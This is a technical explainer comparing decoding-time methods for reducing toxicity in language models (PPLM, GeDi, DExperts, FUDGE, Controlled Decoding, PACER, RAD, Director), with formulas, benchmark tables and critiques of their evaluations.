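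PPLM does seem to beat plain GPT-2, which by the same reasoning would score at least 0.23 on harmless prompts with 10 attempts. But part of that gain could come from the sampling method, because PPLM drew only from the ten most probable tokens, while the other methods used nucleus sampling, which can reach rarer words. PPLM also ran on a larger GPT-2, but this probably made little difference, because Gehman and colleagues found the two sizes about equally toxic without steering. PPLM did much worse in the later DExperts comparison.

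Gehman and colleagues also checked whether detoxification had damaged the language model. Further training raised perplexity on ordinary web text from 18.0 to only 18.6, and vocabulary shifting raised it to 19.0. They reported no perplexity for PPLM, whose fluency was most in doubt.

No method was reliable. On 327 prompts, all the models wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Most of these prompts seemed to be toxic themselves, but some were harmless and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". (The scores come from Perspective API, which also tends to rate African American English as more toxic.)

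### PPLM on a chatbot, and a faster copy

GPT-2 continues documents, whereas a chatbot has to reply to what somebody has just said. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit threads, in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*. They steered its replies towards six attributes, which did not include toxicity: positive, negative, question, science and technology, business, and sport.

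PPLM was too slow for live conversation, so the researchers used it to create training data. They took 1,100 short dialogue excerpts from 100 conversations and set aside a fifth for testing. They used PPLM to generate replies to the rest, then trained a separate set of adapters on those replies for each attribute. An adapter is a small module added on top of a network layer. It compresses the layer's activations into fewer numbers, expands them again and adds the result to the original activations. Training changes only the adapters, which add less than 1.5% to the model's parameters for each attribute. At run time, the chatbot can steer its replies without using the classifier or computing gradients.

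Madotto's doctoral thesis, *Taming the Beast* (2021), gives the complete results. Every method generated ten candidate replies and used the attribute classifier to pick one, so even the plain DialoGPT row includes reranking. A separate classifier then checked whether the reply was positive or negative as intended. Perplexity is averaged over all six attributes.

| Method | Positive | Negative | Perplexity |
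|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.7% | 19.4% | 39.6 |
| Word-level reweighting | 58.2% | 28.9% | 53.0 |
| PPLM | 75.1% | 51.7% | 45.9 |
| Adapters trained on PPLM's replies | 93.0% | 73.1% | 41.6 |

PPLM beat reranking alone and reweighting on both attributes, and the adapters beat PPLM. Human raters also judged that the adapters' replies matched the attributes best. Their ratings of how human the replies seemed did not differ significantly between the methods.

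The adapters did this partly by overusing a few obvious words, such as "horrible" and "terrible" for negative replies and "beautiful" and "wonderful" for positive ones. When someone described putting up Christmas lights, the negative adapter generated the reply, "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." Madotto and colleagues found business harder to control than sport, perhaps because its vocabulary ("car", "store") is less distinctive. They found that replies could sound abrupt when the attribute did not fit the conversation well.

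These results are only indirect evidence about toxicity. All six attributes require the reply to include something, and a few characteristic words are enough for the classifier to detect an attribute. A safe reply has to omit toxic content, which takes more than avoiding rude words. Steering also worked worst when the user's message limited the possible replies, and an insult limits them more than small talk does.

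Madotto and colleagues report 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM and 0.123 for the adapters. The PPLM figure is hard to believe because a 20-token reply would take about 50 minutes. They may have meant seconds per reply, since ten candidates at 14 seconds each, the time Gehman and colleagues measured, would take 140 seconds. Either way, the adapters were about 1,200 times faster. *Every picture tells a story* (2022), which describes a system that writes stories about images in a chosen style, uses the adapters instead of PPLM partly because they are faster.

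### Cheap to train, expensive to run

PPLM's classifier is small, with one weight for each number in the hidden state plus a constant, or about a thousand parameters per attribute. Training it requires labelled texts but no changes to the language model. An operator can adjust the steering strength at any time, switch steering off to get the original model back, or combine several classifiers. The same features make PPLM easy to misuse. Dathathri and colleagues point out that nearly the same mechanism could make a model more toxic, and in the formula above this only requires changing a sign.

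Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, tested PPLM on a chatbot of BlenderBot's size with 217 styles. Their main alternative was a class-conditional language model, for which they added a style label to the end of each conversation in the training data and fine-tuned the whole chatbot to reply in that style. The fine-tuned model matched the requested styles best and was considerably faster than PPLM, which they warn might need too much computation for very large models. However, they point out that PPLM can also steer away from a style, which matters for safety and is not straightforward with labels.

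PPLM is slow because it runs the network many times for each token. Plain GPT-2 needs one forward pass per token. With ten updates, PPLM needs ten backward passes and more than twenty forward ones, because each update runs GPT-2 once to get the probabilities and again to process the provisional token. GeDi, a method from 2020, avoids the backward passes and is much faster per token. PPLM also needs access to the network's activations, so it can't steer a model that a company offers only through an online service. Fine-tuning a large chatbot takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only once, whereas PPLM needs extra compute for every reply.

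## GeDi and DExperts: steering with language models of clean and toxic text

PPLM needs gradients because its classifier gives only one score for a whole text. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), short for "generative discriminator", uses a small language model as the classifier, which can score every possible next token at once. GeDi uses these scores to change the probabilities of the larger model that writes the text, without changing that model's weights.

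### A safety score for every token

The guide is a class-conditional language model. Each of its training texts began with a label, "clean" or "toxic", so its predictions depend on the label. At every step, GeDi runs the guide over the text so far twice, once under each label. The two runs give the probability that each token in the vocabulary would come next in a clean text and in a toxic one.

An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every candidate token, or 50,257 times for each token of the reply with GPT-2's vocabulary. GeDi needs two forward passes of the guide for each token, whatever the vocabulary size, and a graphics card can process both together.

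Bayes' rule turns the guide's probabilities into a safety probability:

P(clean | text) = P(clean) × P(text | clean) / [P(clean) × P(text | clean) + P(toxic) × P(text | toxic)]

Here "text" includes the candidate token. P(clean) and P(toxic) are the priors, the shares of clean and toxic texts assumed beforehand, and they cancel if they are equal.

Suppose there is no earlier text, and the guide gives a token a probability of 0.02 under "clean" and 0.30 under "toxic". With equal priors, its safety probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or 0.0625. A token equally likely under both labels gets 0.5. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so a rare word with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0030 also gets 0.0625. GeDi can therefore penalise a slur that rarely appears even in toxic texts.

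GeDi then uses this safety probability in the usual weighting rule. The recommended guidance strength for detoxification is w = 30, far above the 5 that Arora and colleagues used for Director.

### Polite openings and late insults

The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between token probabilities under the two labels build up. If each of the first 20 tokens of a reply is 1.5 times as probable under "clean" as under "toxic", the odds that the text is clean are 1.5^20 to 1, or about 3,300 to 1.

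Suppose the next candidate is the token from the example above, which is 15 times as probable under "toxic". The odds fall to about 220 to 1, but the safety probability is still 0.996, compared with 0.9997 for a neutral token. Even at w = 30, this lowers the toxic token's weight by only 12% relative to the neutral one. After a polite opening, almost any insult would therefore receive only a small penalty.

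GeDi corrects for this by normalising for length. In the simplest form, it takes the t-th root of each product, where t is the number of tokens, before applying Bayes' rule. In the example, the neutral token then scores 0.595 and the toxic one 0.564. With an exponent of w = 30, the toxic token loses 80% of its weight relative to the neutral one. The exponent is this high partly because normalisation brings the scores closer together.

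The correction also reduces each token's effect as the text gets longer. After 100 clean-leaning tokens instead of 20, the same toxic token would lose only 28% of its weight.

### The token filter

Reweighting makes bad tokens less likely but doesn't rule them out, so GeDi also removes some of them. It ranks the vocabulary by safety probability and keeps the highest-ranked tokens until their reweighted probabilities sum to at least ρ. It also keeps every token whose safety probability is above a threshold τ, and sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.

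The recommended values are ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. In a harmless context, where most tokens score above 0.8, the filter removes very little. When few tokens score that high, it can discard tokens holding up to 80% of the probability. The filter helps with insults late in a text, because a toxic token ranks near the bottom for safety even when reweighting has barely reduced its probability. But it can also remove the most natural next word because a few odd words score slightly higher on safety.

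### Training the guide

Krause and colleagues used the medium-sized GPT-2 as the guide, the same size that PPLM steered, and trained it on Wikipedia Toxic Comments. The training loss has two parts:

L = λ × L_generative + (1 − λ) × L_discriminative

The generative part is the ordinary language-model loss, with the correct label in front of the text. The discriminative part is −log P(correct label | text), where the probability is computed with Bayes' rule as above. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two parts.

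The generative part alone can produce a good language model that is a poor classifier. Most of what makes a comment predictable, such as grammar and common phrases, is the same whether the comment is toxic or not. A guide that learned these patterns but ignored the label could have a fairly low generative loss, yet it would give each label a probability of 0.5 for every text. The discriminative part penalises this, since its loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, for such a prediction and close to zero for a confident correct one. The discriminative part alone would only teach the guide to classify finished texts, and GeDi also needs sensible probabilities for each next token.

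### The detoxification test

Krause and colleagues used GeDi to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and had people rate the toxicity of 100 samples from each model on a scale from 1 (least toxic) to 3. Plain GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45. The two guides they tested lowered the average to 1.17 and 1.13, removing most of the toxicity that the raters had seen.

The ratings for linguistic quality did not fall. GPT-2 XL scored 3.23, and the guided versions scored 3.44 and 3.25. Krause and colleagues conclude that GeDi makes GPT-2 significantly less toxic "without sacrificing linguistic quality". But the test could have missed a small loss. If individual ratings typically vary by 0.8 points, which is a guess, chance alone could change the difference between two averages by about 0.2.

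Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding, which also made the test easier because the guide only has to rank another token above an insult. Greedy decoding also avoids the strange word choices that sampling sometimes makes, but its text tends to be repetitive. To prevent this, they added a repetition penalty of 1.2, which divides the logit of any token that has already appeared by 1.2. For a token with a logit of 10, this cuts its odds against a new token by a factor of about five.

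GeDi's speed is a clearer success.

| Method, on GPT-2 XL | Seconds per token |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.060 |
| GeDi | 0.095 |
| PPLM | 3.116 |

On GPT-2 XL, GeDi takes about 1.6 times as long as the unguided model, while PPLM takes 52 times as long. The extra time GeDi needs depends on the size of the guide relative to the main model. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured a slowdown of 2.9 times in *DExperts* when they used the same guide on GPT-2 Large, which is about half the size of GPT-2 XL. A small guide should therefore add relatively little time to a very large chatbot.

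### DExperts: subtracting a toxic model

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", also steers with clean and toxic text but skips Bayes' rule. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). At each step, DExperts adds the difference between their logits to the logits of the main model:

z_new = z + α × (z_expert − z_anti-expert)

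Because the softmax is exponential, this is the same as multiplying probabilities:

P_new(token) ∝ P(token) × [P_expert(token) / P_anti-expert(token)]^α

A token with a probability of 0.02 under the expert and 0.30 under the anti-expert has a ratio of 1/15. Liu and colleagues used α = 2, so the token's weight is multiplied by 1/225. A token that has the same probability under both models keeps its weight.

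DExperts does not need GeDi's length correction. If GeDi weighted tokens by the odds of clean to toxic instead of the probability of clean, the earlier text would multiply every candidate's odds by the same number. That number cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, leaving the ratio in the DExperts formula. A polite opening therefore does not offset an insult at the end.

Multiplying by such a ratio can also make nonsense tokens more likely. If a nonsense token has a tiny probability under both models but is 100 times more likely under the expert, α = 2 multiplies its weight by 10,000. To prevent this, DExperts first cuts the vocabulary down to the main model's nucleus-sampling shortlist (p = 0.9), then reweights and samples only from those tokens. The drawback for a chatbot is that if an insult has made every token on the shortlist abusive, DExperts can only choose the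 least abusive one.

Comparing the two models can reveal toxicity that involves no rude words. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and a toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word. A list of banned words would miss this, since both words are harmless.

### The comparison on RealToxicityPrompts

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They used each method to generate 25 continuations per prompt for 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, except that they ran PPLM on only 1,000 prompts because it was so slow. Continuations were up to 20 tokens long and sampled with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. They measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL. Diversity is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the length of the text, and time is in seconds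 per continuation.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.82 | 0.186 |
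| DExperts, medium | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.334 |

DExperts produced the least toxic text at every size, and the medium and large versions were about as fluent as a GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text. Compared with GeDi, whose guide is the same size, the medium version had just over half the toxicity probability and half the perplexity, and it was slightly faster.

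PPLM had almost no effect here, although it had looked effective in the earlier test by Gehman and colleagues. The most likely reason is the change in sampling method, since PPLM now used nucleus sampling like the others instead of its usual shortlist of ten tokens. Weak steering is an unlikely explanation, because Liu and colleagues used a step size of 0.20, ten times the original, after trying several values on 20 prompts. The reason is not certain, because the main model and the number of continuations also differed, but much of PPLM's earlier advantage may not have come from its classifier.

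DExperts learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic and 1.4 million that none had, while GeDi's guide had only the much smaller Wikipedia collection. This difference in the amount of data could explain the gap between the two methods, but a test by Liu and colleagues makes that less likely. When they trained the expert and the anti-expert on about 650 comments each, which took about three minutes, toxicity still fell to roughly GeDi's level. This supports their view that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than turning them into a classifier first.

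The contrast between the two models matters more than the quality of either one. When Liu and colleagues generated text from the non-toxic expert alone, the toxicity probability was 0.464, not far below plain GPT-2. Using only the anti-expert, with GPT-2 in place of the expert, reduced it to 0.191, better than GeDi, but perplexity rose to 52.02 and the text became more repetitive. This is probably because an anti-expert trained on internet comments learns their style as well as their abuse, so subtracting it alone penalises both. Adding an expert trained on the same kind of comments cancels out most of the penalty on style.

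### Does GeDi harm fluency?

GeDi's perplexity of 60.03 is the worst in the table and more than twice that of plain GPT-2. This appears to clearly contradict the claim that GeDi does not harm quality. A poor setup by a competitor is not the obvious cause, since Liu and colleagues used the recommended settings and, according to the public code for *DExperts*, ran GeDi with the original developers' program.

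But those settings include the repetition penalty of 1.2, which suits greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues combined it with nucleus sampling, which produces much less repetition. They list no such penalty for the other methods except PPLM, where it was switched off. Ordinary sentences constantly reuse words like "the" and "of", so penalising repetition pushes the model towards less common words, which raises perplexity. GeDi also had the largest share of distinct single words, 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-2, as one would expect if the penalty were having an effect. Liu and colleagues report no run of GeDi without the penalty, so their table doesn't show how much of the harm came from the guide and how much from the penalty.

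Liu and colleagues also collected human ratings on another task, steering positive prompts towards negative endings. GeDi controlled the sentiment almost as well as DExperts, but raters found GeDi's text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. These runs may have the same problem with the repetition penalty.

The claim that GeDi does not harm quality therefore holds only for the greedy decoding that Krause and colleagues tested, on 100 samples per model. It does not apply to sampling with GeDi's recommended settings. A developer who wants varied replies would need to retest GeDi with a weaker penalty, and probably a lower w.

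For 120 prompts, three people compared pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from another method. They rated DExperts less toxic more often than each of the alternatives, and as fluent as plain GPT-2. Its lead over GPT-2 on toxicity was only 10%, but that figure isn't directly comparable to the drop from 0.520 to 0.128 in the table. In the table, a prompt counts as a failure if any of 25 continuations is toxic. The raters saw only one continuation from each model at a time, and most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless.

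### Toxicity scores that change over time

The toxicity figures in the table depend on when Liu and colleagues ran Perspective API, because its developers keep retraining it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts classified as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The toxicity score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" had fallen from 0.87 to 0.01.

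Some of the "toxic" continuations in the earlier studies were probably false alarms of this kind. This doesn't necessarily change which method is best. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the published outputs of GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, and their relative scores barely changed. But the model with further training on non-toxic text looked less toxic relative to the others than it had before.

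Comparisons between papers are riskier. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when it was published, but the same text scored 23.6% a few months later. Its developers had compared it with other methods using scores copied from the DExperts paper, and UDDIA looked worse against those methods when everything was rescored together. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison at the same time and treating unreleased outputs as impossible to compare safely.

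### What the guides require

Neither method changes the main model's weights or needs gradients during generation. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* groups GeDi and DExperts together because their main requirement is an extra trained model. For GPT-2 Large, GeDi's guide model adds about 46% to the number of parameters in memory. DExperts needs two extra models, which together add 32% at the small size, 92% at medium and 200% at large. The small version's text was the least toxic of all, though less fluent than that of the larger two.

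The extra models don't need to come from the same developer as the main one. Liu and colleagues used their GPT-2 experts to steer GPT-3 Ada, a model that OpenAI offered only through an online service. The service returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but the experts still cut the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. But the extra models must divide text into the same tokens as the main model, because GeDi and DExperts both combine the models' predictions token by token.

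## FUDGE and PACER: steering with a classifier that reads unfinished sentences

GeDi and DExperts use whole language models as guides. FUDGE, short for "Future Discriminators for Generation", uses an ordinary classifier that takes a text and outputs a single probability. Yang and Klein trained this classifier on unfinished text because that is what it scores during decoding. FUDGE uses the classifier's output in the weighting rule with w = 1. Unlike PPLM, it needs only the language model's output probabilities, not its activations.

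### Labels for unfinished sentences

Yang and Klein turn each labelled text into many training examples, one for each prefix (the first token, the first two tokens, and so on), and give every prefix the label of the whole text. For example, if each word is one token, the toxic comment "You are a complete idiot" becomes five training examples, from "You" to the full sentence, all labelled toxic.

| Prefix | Label in training | Insulting so far? |
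|---|---|---|
| You | toxic | no |
| You are | toxic | no |
| You are a | toxic | no |
| You are a complete | toxic | no |
| You are a complete idiot | toxic | yes |

The first four labels look like mistakes, because the insult only arrives with the fifth word. But the classifier's task is to predict whether the finished text will be toxic, and other comments balance these labels out. "You are a complete gentleman" gives the same four prefixes the label "safe". If n training texts begin with a certain prefix and s of them are safe, the training loss for that prefix is

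−s log p − (n − s) log(1 − p)

where p is the classifier's probability of "safe". The loss is lowest at p = s/n. If 3 out of 10 comments that begin "You are a" turn out to be safe, the classifier should learn to output 0.3.

Long prefixes rarely occur twice, so the classifier has to generalise from similar prefixes. It also learns which openings are common in abuse. "You" probably begins a larger share of insults than of polite comments, so FUDGE would make a chatbot less likely to start a reply with "You", even if it was going to write "You are right".

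Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, trained a classifier on prefixes to recognise which character in a role-playing game is speaking. In one example, a sea witch greets a mermaid, and the classifier's confidence that the witch is speaking rises from 0.52 after "Hey" to 0.55 after "Hey there" and 0.998 after "Hey there Mermaid!" A toxicity classifier that worked this well would have little influence on a reply until the decisive word.

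Training on prefixes helps the classifier with unfinished text. When it had to identify which of 427 characters was speaking, it was right for 80.5% of unfinished messages, compared with 75.3% for a version trained only on complete ones. It was slightly worse on complete messages, at 84.3% compared with 86.5%.

### Two hundred candidates

Because FUDGE uses an ordinary classifier, scoring GPT-2's whole vocabulary at every step would take about a million classifier runs for a 20-token reply. Yang and Klein therefore score only the language model's 200 most probable tokens at each step, which reduces the number of runs to 4,000. They also use a small classifier, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time). FUDGE generated 420 texts of 80 tokens in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

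Cutting the candidates to 200 did little harm in a test where GPT-2 had to write about a given topic. Yang and Klein counted how many different words from a hidden list of related words appeared in each text. The average was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

The shortlist matters most for safety when all the candidates on it are bad. Suppose the reply is "You are a complete" and only two candidates remain: "idiot", with a probability of 0.6 and a safety score of 0.02, and "moron", with 0.4 and 0.01. The products are 0.012 and 0.004. After rescaling, "idiot" has a probability of 75% and "moron" 25%, so the reply will contain an insult. A higher guidance strength doesn't help, since at w = 5 "idiot" rises to 98%. Even if "gentleman" has a safety score of 0.99, FUDGE can't choose it because it isn't on the shortlist.

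This is unlikely with 200 candidates, but later researchers kept far fewer. Arora and colleagues let FUDGE choose among only ten tokens when they compared it with Director on toxic prompts, and they found that it barely improved safety. A good future discriminator can partly make up for a short list by steering the reply away before it reaches "You are a complete".

### A test on Shakespeare's couplets

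Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topic control and making translations more formal, but not on toxicity. In the poetry test, GPT-2 received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE used a separate classifier for each requirement and added up their log-probabilities.

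FUDGE met all three requirements in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and none for PPLM or plain GPT-2. Shakespeare's own couplets met them only 45% of the time, mainly because the checking program rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations. The constraint made the text less fluent, with average perplexity rising from 44.3 for plain GPT-2 to 70.9 for FUDGE.

One of the successful lines shows how predicting the ending helps. The line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE could have written "clear" straight away, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

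Training data is easier to label for poetry than for toxicity, because a program can check metre and rhyme. Yang and Klein had GPT-2 write 10 million texts and labelled them automatically, so the classifiers learned from text by the same model they would later guide. Toxicity classifiers, by contrast, usually learn from comments that people wrote and other people labelled. For example, *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) uses a toxicity version of FUDGE as a baseline, with a classifier trained on the Jigsaw collection of labelled comments.

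### The classifier may predict the wrong writer

Bayes' rule is exact only if P(safe | text so far) is the probability that the unguided language model would finish the text safely. A classifier trained on internet comments instead estimates how often internet users finish it safely, which can be very different.

Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to begin a reply with "You" or "That". Without guidance, it finishes safely 90% of the time after "You" and 60% of the time after "That", so 75% of its replies are safe. The exact rule would raise the probability of "You" to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

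Now suppose that 40% of the classifier's training comments beginning with "You" are safe, compared with 80% of those beginning with "That". FUDGE would lower the probability of "You" to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 33%. If guidance stopped after the first token, 70% of the replies would be safe, fewer than with no guidance.

In practice, guidance continues and can correct some of the damage. The mismatch also shrinks as the reply gets longer, because less text is left to predict, and it disappears once the reply is complete.

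Yang and Klein's translation test used a classifier trained on writing by people other than those in the test material. With a translation model fine-tuned on the test material, FUDGE raised the average formality score only from 0.41 to 0.48. The mismatch in the classifier's training data could be one reason for the small gain, but a translation also has to keep the meaning of the original, which limits how much its style can change.

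### Controlled Decoding: learning from the model's own replies

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, address this mismatch by training the classifier to predict what the language model itself would write. They call it a prefix scorer. It estimates the value

V(text so far) = E[r(finished reply)]

where r is the reward, a score for the finished reply, and E is the average over all the ways the unguided language model might finish it. The decoding rule is

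P(token) ∝ P_LM(token) × exp(λ × V(text so far + token))

where λ controls the strength of guidance. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off, at each token, between a higher expected reward and staying close to the original model's probabilities.

If the reward is the logarithm of a safety probability, Controlled Decoding resembles the earlier weighting rule, with λ in place of w, but it penalizes risky openings more heavily. Suppose an opening leads half the time to a reply with a safety probability of 0.99 and half the time to one with 0.01. The weighting rule uses the ordinary average, 0.5, while Controlled Decoding averages the logarithms, which at λ = 1 has the same effect as a safety probability of about 0.1.

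The first of two ways to train the scorer is to apply FUDGE's method to the model's own text. The language model writes complete replies, a reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training leads to the same kind of solution as training on the true values directly.

The second method, CD-Q, can use replies that someone else wrote. Its target for each prefix is the average of the scorer's own values for all possible next tokens, weighted by the language model's probabilities. For example, if the model would continue "You are" with "wrong" 70% of the time (value 0.9) and "pathetic" 30% of the time (value 0.1), the target for "You are" is 0.66. The reward model scores only complete replies, and repeated training passes information from those scores back to earlier and earlier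 prefixes. CD-Q could therefore learn from existing collections of abusive comments and still predict the chatbot's behaviour, provided the chatbot's next-token probabilities are available during training.

However, choosing tokens this way did little to make a small version of Google's PaLM 2 more helpful and harmless. A better method was to have the model write several alternative blocks of up to 32 tokens, keep the block with the highest score, and continue from there. But this still worked less well than writing several complete replies and picking the best with the original reward model.

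This is probably because the scorers were not very accurate. Given two complete replies, they picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that the training data was noisy. Predicting the right writer is therefore not enough if the predictions are poor. The test also measured helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it doesn't show how much either method reduced toxicity.

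A CD-Q scorer trained for one size of PaLM 2 also transferred to a different size, where guiding the model block by block worked about as well as picking the best complete reply. The two models belong to the same family, so this is a much smaller change than going from internet users to a chatbot.

### PACER: checking a few tokens, then the whole reply

PACER (Partial And Complete Efficient Re-ranking) also scores partial replies as the chatbot writes them, then chooses among the complete ones. Shuster and colleagues developed it for role-playing chatbots that failed to keep to their assigned characters. In one conversation, a chatbot playing a guest told a thief, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!"

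PACER runs the classifier at only about 5% of token positions. At each of these, it rescores the ten most probable tokens for each partial reply in the beam search. The classifier then reranks the completed replies.

The table shows how often the classifier judged replies to be in character, and how long each method took relative to the plain chatbot.

| Method | Positions checked | In character | Relative time |
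|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | none | 88.4% | 1× |
| Reranking complete replies only | none | 93.0% | 1.1× |
| Rescoring tokens only | 100% | 93.6% | 11.2× |
| PACER | 5% | 93.3% | 1.2× |
| PACER | 33% | 94.6% | 3.8× |
| PACER | 100% | 96.3% | 11.5× |

Rescoring tokens at every position, as FUDGE does, was barely better than reranking complete replies and took ten times as long. The low-compute version of PACER scored only 0.3 points higher than reranking alone. These scores are also biased, because the same kind of classifier both chose and scored the replies. It rated only 92.8% of human players' messages as in character, so PACER's 96.3% probably means that its replies suited the classifier, not that it stayed in character better than people did.

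Human ratings of about 100 conversations per model are less encouraging for PACER. With the basic chatbot, PACER reduced the share of messages with a mistaken identity from 6.45% to 4.27%, compared with 5.56% for reranking alone. But in the other three set-ups that Shuster and colleagues tested, reranking alone produced fewer mistakes than PACER. For example, when the chatbot could read more of the conversation, the share was 4.81% with reranking alone and 7.13% with PACER.

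Checking 5% of positions means checking about one token in a 20-token reply, so PACER could easily miss an insult while the reply is being written. The final reranking would then have to avoid replies with missed insults, which only works if at least one complete reply is safe. PACER was also slower than FUDGE in Arora and colleagues' test on toxic prompts, so its speed advantage isn't guaranteed.

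### Reward-Augmented Decoding: reusing earlier computation

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) checks candidates at every position but uses less computation for each check. Its classifier is GPT-2 Small with a new output layer. This network processes text only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change the activations for earlier tokens. RAD stores those activations and computes new ones only for the candidate token.

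With 20 candidates at each step, a classifier that rereads the whole reply so far for each candidate processes 4,200 tokens for a 20-token reply, while RAD processes 400. For a 500-token reply, the totals are about 2.5 million and 10,000.

RAD also gives less weight to the doubtful labels on early prefixes. For a training text of l tokens, the loss is

L = Σ_t t × (r_t − r)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r_t is the classifier's score after t tokens and r is the label of the whole text. In "You are a complete idiot", the prefix "You" gets 1/15 of the weight and the full sentence gets 5/15.

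During decoding, RAD keeps the k most probable tokens and multiplies each one's probability by exp(β × score), where the score runs from 0 to 1 and β sets the strength of the steering. At β = 100, a token that scores 0.05 higher than another gets a multiplier about 150 times larger.

Deng and Raffel tested RAD on GPT-2 Large with harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations per prompt. They rescored the older methods' outputs with the 2023 version of Perspective API, so the toxicity figures are lower than in the DExperts comparison.

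| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 0.240 | 32.58 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 0.055 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, large | 0.201 | 0.021 | 32.41 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 |

At β = 100, RAD produced less toxic text than any older method. Toxicity fell steadily as β rose, so the classifier was having an effect. Twenty candidate tokens nearly always included a safe one, though this is much easier to achieve with harmless prompts than with insults.

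RAD's apparent advantage in fluency is less reliable. The perplexities for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts are the same as in the DExperts paper, where plain GPT-2 scored 25.45. Here GPT-2 scores 11.31, so the figures aren't all comparable. Choosing from only 20 tokens also keeps out rare words, which lowers perplexity. With 50 candidates at β = 100, RAD's perplexity was 18.97.

RAD worked less well on LLaMA 65B, a much larger model from Meta. At β = 100, it cut the toxicity probability from 0.215 to 0.081. Deng and Raffel think this is because LLaMA and GPT-2 split text into different tokens, which distorts the classifier's scores. They recommend building the classifier from a small model in the same family as the main one.

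They estimate that RAD takes 3.4 times as much computation as plain decoding on GPT-2 Large but only 1.03 times as much on LLaMA 65B, because the classifier is tiny compared with the larger model. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the actual slowdown can be far greater. For example, PPLM takes 4 times as much computation as plain decoding by the same count, but Liu and colleagues measured it as about 270 times slower. RAD also has to store activations for every candidate, which takes up memory and slows decoding.

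RAD still needs more computation and memory as the number of candidates grows. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) later removed this problem in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* with a version that scores all the candidates in one pass.

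## Director: a language model with its own safety classifier

Arora and colleagues built Director's classifier into the chatbot by giving the language model a second output layer. This layer, the classifier head, scores every token in the vocabulary for safety while the language-model head computes each token's probability. In FUDGE, a separate classifier has to score each candidate token, so the extra computation grows with the number of candidates. Director avoids this growth.

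### Two output layers on one network

The chatbot is an encoder-decoder transformer with about 400 million parameters. Its 22-layer encoder processes the conversation once, and its two-layer decoder runs once for each token of the reply. Each time, the decoder condenses the conversation and the unfinished reply into 1,024 numbers, the hidden state h, which both heads take as input.

The language-model head has a row of 1,024 weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by h, number by number, and adding up the results gives that token's logit for the softmax function. The classifier head has the same shape but its own weights. For a token v with weights u_v, it computes

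P(safe | text so far + v) = σ(u_v · h), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so one token can only gain probability if others lose it. Sigmoid scores are independent of each other, which suits safety because thousands of possible next tokens may be harmless at the same point.

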